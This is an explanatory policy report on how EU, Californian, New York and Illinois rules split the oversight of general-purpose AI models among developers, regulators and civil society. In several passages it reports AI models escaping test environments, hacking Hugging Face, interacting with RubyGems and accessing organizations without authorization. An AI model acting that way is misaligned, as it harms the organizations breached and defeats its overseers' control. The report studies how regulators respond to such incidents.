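# How states, developers and civil society can share the oversight of general-purpose AI models

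## The duties of oversight and the parties who could perform them

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets two main tests for a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). The model must show "significant generality", meaning that it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. Debiasi explains these tests for public officials in *Understanding General Purpose AI*. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples.

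*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on how companies make general-purpose models. Training begins with self-supervision, in which engineers hide words in an enormous body of text and the model learns to fill them in. This gives the model an internal representation that people can adapt to almost any task. A tool for screening job applicants, by contrast, learns one task from examples with known answers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

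A developer is a company that trains a model and offers it to others; the term in EU law is "provider". Developers publish safety promises, government offices test models and threaten fines, and nonprofits and journalists look for problems the others missed. How well this oversight works depends on which tasks each party is able to do.

### Seven duties in one imaginary release

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, is about to release a general-purpose model named Heron.

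Someone first has to set the rules. A rule might require Larkfield to measure how much Heron helps an untrained person plan a cyberattack, and to hold the model back if the help passes a certain level. The rule could be in a statute, an industry code or Larkfield's own safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will assess and manage severe risks.

Engineers then test Heron on several hundred hacking tasks, first with its safeguards off and then with them on, and count how many it completes each time. The first count measures what the model can do, and the second measures the risk that remains for the public.

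Verifying a developer's claims is a separate duty from testing its models, although people often confuse the two. Larkfield announces that it tested Heron for three weeks and that a filter stops nearly all requests for help with weapons. A verifier checks that announcement, for example by finding out whether Larkfield tested the same version it now sells and whether the filter runs for every customer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based body that brings together companies, academics and officials, separates three levels of verification: reviewing commitments and records, observing how the model behaves, and technical proof, for instance from hardware that can confirm what is running on it.

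Suppose two assistants run on Heron, a general-purpose AI model. In the model's second month on sale, a hospital's booking assistant deletes appointments and a bank's assistant deletes notes on customers' accounts. Each organization sees one odd failure, and only a body that collects incident reports from both can spot the common cause. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some laws, escaped control or came close to causing harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that anyone designing a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must report and who may do so voluntarily, and who receives the information.

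Someone then has to investigate why Heron deletes things. The investigator needs logs, internal messages and conversations with the engineers. Larkfield may cooperate, but an investigator without the power to compel it sees only what the company chooses to show. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the European Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations.

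The investigators find that Larkfield skipped a test it had announced, so the next duty is to impose a sanction. Fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can reach 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Larkfield turns over €2 billion a year, its largest possible fine is €60 million. The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market.

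Last, a patient who missed treatment because of the deleted appointment wants an answer. Incident reports help people find patterns, but someone also has to respond to individual complaints. McNeil reported that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for users and another for whistleblowers inside the companies. A Larkfield engineer could use the second to report the skipped test, though legal protection for that engineer is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

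Governments are better prepared for some oversight duties than for others. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public documents, so it may miss work that officials have not made public.

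### What each party brings and lacks

Developers have the engineers, and they know what went into a model, which tests it failed during development and which customers use it for what. But they also earn money when it ships, which is an obvious problem. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner whom Debiasi quotes, compared industry self-regulation to "putting kids in a candy shop". Bommasani and colleagues add that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. Publishing everything a developer knows would therefore still leave gaps.

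States can legally compel developers to cooperate with oversight. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

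The AI Office has few specialists to read the replies. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave the European Parliament a similar figure for the safety unit, over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The Commission announced another 38 at the end of July. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

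Britain has weaker legal powers than the EU but a larger team of testers. Its AI Security Institute, a research organization inside a government department, has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. The institute says this access comes from close collaboration with the companies. Britain and the EU also compete for staff. Transformer found that at least two members of the EU's AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

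Procedure also slows states down. The AI Office's enforcement powers began two years after the AI Act entered into force. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation which found that tight staffing and budgets had hampered enforcement and that worries about competitiveness had slowed the law's implementation.

A state body is not automatically independent. The US testing center, CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

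Civil society means nonprofits, academics, journalists, unions and user groups that act outside government and business. This independence is its main strength. Bommasani and colleagues add that it includes thousands of people willing to probe models, far more than any company employs to do so, and that they come from more varied places and professions than developers' staff. They are often the first to notice a harm.

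Civil society groups and independent researchers lack access to models and regulators. Many developers' terms of service forbid safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks losing their account or facing legal action. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Access to regulators is also limited. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum, and *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, calls it the only formal mechanism for civil society in the law's implementation. Applications closed in September 2025, but in late April 2026 EDRi and its allies, 35 organizations and researchers in all, were still asking for a timetable. These groups may also have little money. Statewatch, a signatory that published the appeal as *Joint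 letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, asks for donations from £1 a month on the same page, while the British institute has £66 million.

Commercial auditors and testing firms fit none of these three groups. They are businesses, but they do not build the models they examine, and their work may serve the public even when the developer pays for it. A contractor can often see logs that Larkfield would never show a university, but its contract can restrict what it publishes. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish contractors from assessors who have no commercial tie to the developer. They want outside evaluations to come with a statement of how long and how deep the evaluator's access was, whether the developer paid, and whether the developer limited what the evaluator could disclose.

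The World Internet Conference proposes dividing responsibilities according to each party's actual control over models and their uses, access to information and capacity to respond. If these were the only criteria, developers would do most of the work. Developers are well represented among the proposal's contributors, who include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. However, the Conference would give independent testing and verification to research institutes and specialist evaluators, and ask them to explain their conflicts of interest.

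### From company control to state control

Self-regulation means that companies set and police their own rules, alone or through an industry body. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) used a wider definition that also included guidelines unions, employers or nonprofits adopt among themselves.

Under co-regulation, companies or mixed groups write or apply the detailed rules under a law that the state can enforce. The EU's 2003 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making describes a legislative act that sets the objectives and entrusts recognized parties in the field with achieving them. A current example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.

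A backstop is the state's power to step in with orders, fines or its own rules when companies fail. It can work even if the state never uses it. Between 2009 and 2011, phone manufacturers agreed with the European Commission to standardize the sockets on their chargers. The Penguin Companion to EU describes this as self-regulation that the Commission extracted by explicitly threatening legislation.

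Oversight arrangements range from company control to state control. At one end, Larkfield writes and polices its own safety framework. The next steps toward state control are an industry code, the same code backed by a credible threat of legislation, and then co-regulation. At the other end, a government writes the rules, tests Heron with its own staff and punishes breaches. A backstop can support any of these arrangements except the last.

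Each duty has its own position on the line, so a single model can sit at several places at once. Larkfield might write its own rules while a state institute tests Heron and a court decides on the fine. Whether AI "should be self-regulated" is therefore too broad a question to be very useful.

The 2003 agreement ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. A strict reading would rule out both for much of AI policy, since the AI Act's list of systemic risks (large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause) includes threats to fundamental rights. But the restriction did not last. EDRi complained in an earlier briefing that the proposed successor to the agreement did not mention non-legislative measures. The 2003 agreement's definitions are still useful.

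### Why general-purpose models make the split hard

Oversight is fairly easy to divide when a tool has one purpose. The developer of a hiring tool knows who will use it and can test it on past applicants whose outcomes are on file. Wang and colleagues list three properties that make such a test useful to a regulator: it has an obvious target, it covers the situations in which the tool will be used, and a second evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. Tests of general-purpose models have none of these properties, because nobody knows at release whether a model like Heron will write children's stories, draft contracts or book hospital appointments, and a customer's later adjustments can change its behavior even on the same task.

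As a result, the knowledge that oversight needs is split between Larkfield, which knows the model, and the hospital, which knows its patients but cannot look inside the model. No single agency has all the expertise either, because copyright, defamation and biological weapons belong to separate fields of law with separate specialists.

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should mostly regulate uses and their consequences. Rules for the model itself must rely mostly on technical measures, such as the computing power used in training, and tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A computing threshold can miss a disinformation bot that took little computing power to train, and can catch a harmless climate model. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers under three conditions: use-based rules are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the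 technology; and the benefits exceed the harms.

These exceptions may need to be wider than they sound. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Stan reported. The failure did not involve any customer's use of the models, so a rule about customers' uses would not have covered it.

Training a general-purpose model takes so much data and computing power that a few companies supply the models on which everyone else builds. This concentration makes rules easier to enforce, because a regulator has few companies to supervise. It also means that most of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company selling it.

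Slow verification is another difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues named Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. When the AI Office's enforcement powers began 17 months later, officials and reporters were discussing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol. A test result describes one version of a model, and if a regulator takes a year to verify it, few people may still be using that version.

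Firms further down the chain depend on what the developer tells them. Debiasi explains that under the AI Act, a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system must meet the requirements for that system. The company that sells the booking assistant must therefore answer for a model it did not train, and needs Larkfield's documentation to do so. If something goes wrong, the blame is hard to divide. Courts have long handled faulty components by separating the part from the finished product, but Wang and colleagues argue that adapting a model changes the part itself, so judges will have to work out who altered what. Liability also usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, and Larkfield can say with some justification that it did not foresee the model's use in a hospital.

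A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so a researcher who reports it only to Larkfield leaves Larkfield's competitors and their customers exposed.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No trial has compared the results of assigning these duties to different parties. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy has to draw on several kinds of evidence, because the science of evaluating models is still immature.

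Legal texts establish which powers exist, and early enforcement shows which ones officials use. Theories of regulation predict how companies and watchdogs will behave under each arrangement. Experiments and statistics from older industries can test some of those predictions. This evidence comes closest to measuring cause and effect, but it concerns products that change much more slowly than AI models. Case histories cover decades of shared oversight, long enough to show whether it decayed or recovered, but they rarely isolate the reason.

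Evidence about AI itself is more direct but more limited. Studies that score developers against their promises mostly measure what companies disclose, so a company with good documentation can score well even if its practices are poor. What outside assessors can report depends on how much access they had. Incident databases record only what somebody noticed and chose to report, so a rising count can reflect more harm or better reporting. Detailed accounts of single incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, show who acted, how quickly and with what information, but not how often such failures happen.

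## How the European Union splits the duties

Under the AI Act, developers do most of the everyday oversight of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can check that work and punish failures. Outside experts wrote the Code of Practice, which contains the detailed instructions. Each developer can decide whether to sign it.

### From a legal duty to a fine

Article 53 of the Act applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Larkfield, the imaginary company behind the model Heron, would have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and pass information to companies that build products on Heron. It would also have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties.

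Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, to assess and reduce those risks. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put about 33 models above this threshold, although the Code's drafters wanted their strictest chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time. The gap is smaller than it looks because one company can have several models, but Prović still calls the threshold crude. The Commission can change it without new legislation.

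Articles 53 and 55 are deliberately broad. Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but European standards bodies can take years to write them. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. The AI Office helps outside parties draft a code. The office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers the duties in both articles.

*Article 56* also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025. The drafters finished the Code on July 10, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the Commission could have used this power. The Commission and the Board judged the Code adequate.

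The Commission could also use Article 56 to give the Code "general validity" across the EU, which might make it much less voluntary. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, notes that the Act never defines "general validity". On one reading, it would bind companies that never signed the Code, much as Germany can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry. On a narrower reading, those companies could still comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

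A developer that signs the Code gets lighter supervision. The European Commission explains in its guidance that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A developer that does not sign must show another way that it obeys the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time.

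*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes a possible incentive not to sign. A company might calculate that officials will first pursue signatories that break their commitments, which would make it safer to stay out. The two developers that the AI Office has pressed hardest so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed, but both had also disclosed that their models hacked other organizations. Their treatment therefore shows that signing gives little protection after an incident, not that it attracts attention.

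Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers over developers. Suppose it suspects that Larkfield skipped a safety test:

- Under Article 91, it can ask for documents and information. If Larkfield does not answer, the office can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
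- Under Article 92, it can evaluate Heron itself and demand the access it needs to do so.
- Under Article 93, it can tell Larkfield to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a developer's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, and the 3% limit applies to those above it. A small developer that turns over €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of a year's sales.

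A developer can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, but its model need not be dangerous. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as a separate ground. Larkfield could therefore be fined for a misleading answer even if Heron turned out to be safe.

### What the Code asks of developers

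The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter offers a form on which developers record what authorities and downstream companies need to know. The Copyright chapter covers how developers collect material from the web and limit infringement. Prović notes that the courts still decide whether a developer that follows this chapter has obeyed EU copyright law as a whole.

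The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Larkfield would first write a safety framework that sets risk thresholds. It would test Heron at planned points during development and compare the results with the thresholds. Then it would have to decide explicitly whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. When Heron goes on sale, or shortly afterwards, Larkfield would send the AI Office a report on the model's safety. It would also need a process for reporting serious incidents.

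Larkfield would write the framework containing the thresholds, run most of the tests and write the report on the results. The Code requires outside evaluations only in specific circumstances. During the drafting, civil society groups pushed for mandatory external assessments, while companies argued that the Code should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements. The final text is a compromise that leaves much of the testing with the company that wants to sell the model.

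Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four roles:

- *Risk oversight.* At Larkfield, a committee of the board might supervise how the company handles systemic risk.
- *Risk ownership.* The head of research might manage the risks from Heron and answer for them.
- *Risk support and monitoring.* A chief risk officer with no sales targets might help the head of research and keep watch on the work.
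- *Risk assurance.* An internal auditor might check whether the whole arrangement functions.

Larkfield would have to describe these roles in its safety framework. It would also have to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. An auditor with these resources could well discover the skipped test. But all four people in this example work for Larkfield and report to it first.

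The meaning of the roles is still a little unsettled. The Commission published its study of Commitment 8 on October 28, 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code. The study focuses on the four roles because they need the most clarification. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Over 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed through workshops and written comments, and the text went through four rounds in eleven months. Prović, who works for the AI Office, thinks this process may be more accessible than ordinary standard-setting, where participation fees can exclude small organizations, but also warns of tokenism, in which organizers invite many groups but their participation has no effect.

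Developers had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the Code's drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a nonprofit that tracks lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The AI Office held that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, and it had promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. This argument has some merit, because a developer knows best whether a proposed test is feasible. But a developer also knows which rules would burden it most, and groups that only receive the minutes can't respond during the workshop.

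The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also absent from the list of signatories. Not signing does not exempt any of these companies from the Act. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office's new staff would monitor Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as well as American ones.

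The signatories have set up a taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently. Meta has not signed the Code, and civil society groups cannot because they have no models to sign for, so neither is on the taskforce. This puts them at a disadvantage, because many of the Code's terms still need interpretation. The AI Office is involved at every stage. It organized the drafting, helped judge the result, chairs the taskforce and enforces the law.

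Civil society now has a formal place in the Advisory Forum, which gives advice but has no power over developers. EDRi and its allies were still waiting for the forum in April 2026, and it held its second meeting on November 16. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its members elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata to represent commercial ones.

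### From friendly talks to formal requests

Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the AI Office's supervision during that year as very cooperative. On July 31, 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

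Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to some of the most advanced developers on August 24. The office asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers received no request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

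The same week, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. After a year of informal supervision, these companies had either ignored informal questions or still not published the summary of their training data that the law requires.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

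In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents themselves, which included OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. This is the clearest example so far of what the legal power adds, because a testing institute that depends on developers' goodwill could have asked for more but could not have threatened a fine.

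The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Uuk reports that the office also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the AI Office had used only the first of its four powers in its two most prominent cases.

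It is too early to tell whether any of this has made models safer. The Commission has announced no findings from the replies. If OpenAI and Anthropic have improved their test environments since the summer, they may have done so because of the requests, or because the breaches embarrassed them and alarmed their customers.

### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

Both summer incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If it does not, EU law leaves developers to oversee their own models before release, when some of the most dangerous experiments take place.

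In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explained that the AI Act is a product law, with rules that depend on a company placing something on the market or putting it into service. A company has done neither with a model that is still in the laboratory, even if the model has reached another company's servers. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model.

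The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. On this view, a company that let a model escape may have failed to assess risk properly, whether or not the model was for sale. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case against OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms.

The Code gives the Commission some support, because signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as at release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the chapter containing this commitment. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so a developer could argue that it had not violated the Act even if it had broken a Code commitment. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies kept their Code commitments, which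 include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

In a case from May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report that the Act required. It therefore considers that developers must report at least some testing accidents. The case also shows that a reporting duty achieves little when the developer stays silent and officials have no other way to find out.

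Recalling a model might not solve the problem either. Pandit pointed out that a developer can announce that it has fixed the fault, or switch off that model and use another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which precautions they could demand, such as disconnecting a model from the internet until its developer has dealt with the safety problem. If a model escaped during testing, such a precaution would probably help more than a sales ban, because the model would not yet be for sale.

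### Experts, complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and can alert the office to systemic risks. An alert can prompt the office to evaluate a model, but the Commission decides whether to act, and the panel cannot issue orders or fines.

The panel has already had a small influence on enforcement. Its members contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting with Virkkunen on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They first met in person on November 23 and discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a University of Oxford computer scientist who specializes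 in verifying and controlling AI systems.

The AI Office has confidential channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on a general-purpose model and want to report its developer, but all three are harder to use than they seem.

If another company built the hospital's booking assistant on Heron, the patient who missed treatment would probably have to approach a national authority, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The assistant's maker could report Larkfield through the downstream channel, but it might hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on.

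The national authorities may not be ready for their duties. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single contact point, though this was due in August 2025. The figure comes from the European Parliament's research service, as reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Earlier drafts of the Code included provisions to protect whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive. Prović doubts that the directive would protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States.

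### Too slow and too small?

The most obvious limit on the AI Office is still its number of specialists. In July it had 36 evaluators, about one for each of the 33 models Prović had counted a year earlier, and developers have released many more since. The planned recruits will help, but the office also has to read the copyright answers of over 30 companies, process complaints and prepare possible proceedings against two of the world's best-funded developers.

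Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient. He told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called the first requests a necessary step but argued that requests alone cannot enforce the Act.

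The Commission denies that it lacks the means of enforcement. When a journalist asked in September about a proposal to slow AI development, a spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. A few days earlier, Regnier had similarly called the Act "fully enforced". This is a mostly fair description of the legal texts, apart from the dispute over testing, but it was premature as a description of the AI Office's work, since the office had sent its first requests less than three weeks before Regnier spoke.

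Some of the delay is reasonable, because a regulator that wants its decisions to survive in court has to ask questions and study the answers before it punishes anyone. It would be more worrying if the AI Office were still only asking questions in a year.

Faster enforcement would still leave the problem of checking what developers claim. In November 2026 three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signers call for the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also note that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify these, for example by checking how much computing power a developer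 used or whether its evaluation results are accurate.

The AI Office has begun to work out who should evaluate models and how. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office also invited experts to a further workshop on how to evaluate models with systemic risk. Until the office settles such questions, Larkfield has considerable freedom to decide who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate Heron.

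## How the United States and other countries split the duties

American officials, like the AI Office, have to decide who is qualified and independent enough to check a developer's claims. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so the answer depends on a few state laws, older consumer law and promises developers have made to the White House.

### California's "trust but verify" law

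California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. Technology companies had called that bill too rigid, according to Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. After the veto, Newsom asked experts for advice, and the "trust but verify" approach comes from the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

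Under SB 53, developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what they say. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law takes this approach because AI changes so quickly that early rules may prove ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting may leave the public exposed.

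The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Larkfield were one, the law would require it to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

SB 53 would also require Larkfield to tell the state about its assessments of catastrophic risk from using Heron inside the company. The law explicitly covers internal use, whereas there is dispute over how far the AI Act applies before a model is sold.

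California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, takes reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public (Governor of California, 2025). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company of Larkfield's size, and far below the EU's maximum fine.

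California can receive reports from AI developers, but it has much less power to check on the developers themselves. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the necessary materials and let the attorney general see the results. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the law (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Officials therefore rely mostly on what developers and their employees tell them.

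The public sees even less, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Secrecy can protect a whistleblower's identity or hide a security flaw from attackers, but it also prevents a nonprofit from learning whether Larkfield reported an incident or what officials did with the report.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Larkfield engineer who ran the tests would probably qualify, but a colleague in sales who heard about the skipped test might not. The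 colleague could perhaps use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking.

Few people have the expertise to do this checking, and they move between the parties. Since contributing to the Carnegie study, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

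New York and Illinois have copied much of California's design. Their laws also make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The biggest difference is that Illinois requires audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main state bodies | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
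| Who must hire an outside auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Every large frontier developer, once a year |
| What the public can read | The developer's framework | The developer's framework | The developer's framework and a summary of the audit |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and defends their emphasis on disclosure. It argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so compulsory transparency is the right place to start.

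In Illinois, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

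These audits check compliance, which is narrower than safety. Suppose Larkfield's framework allows it to release Heron unless the model helps beginners complete 90% of a set of hacking tasks. That threshold is very lax, but an auditor could still truthfully report that Larkfield had complied, as long as the framework covered the topics the law lists.

Anthropic proposed a broader kind of audit in June 2026. Under its plan, an independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a judgment on whether the report described the risks correctly. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish criticism freely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules. When it endorsed SB 53, it argued that compulsory disclosure would make competition fairer by requiring rivals to do what more careful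 companies already do voluntarily.

Other states are still preparing. Virginia's legislature asked one of its commissions to study licenses for AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### SB 813, AB 1405 and the approval of auditors

California has decided who may call themselves an AI auditor before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed the two laws that do this, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. The text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in the state. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is therefore misleading in calling the laws "new audit requirements".

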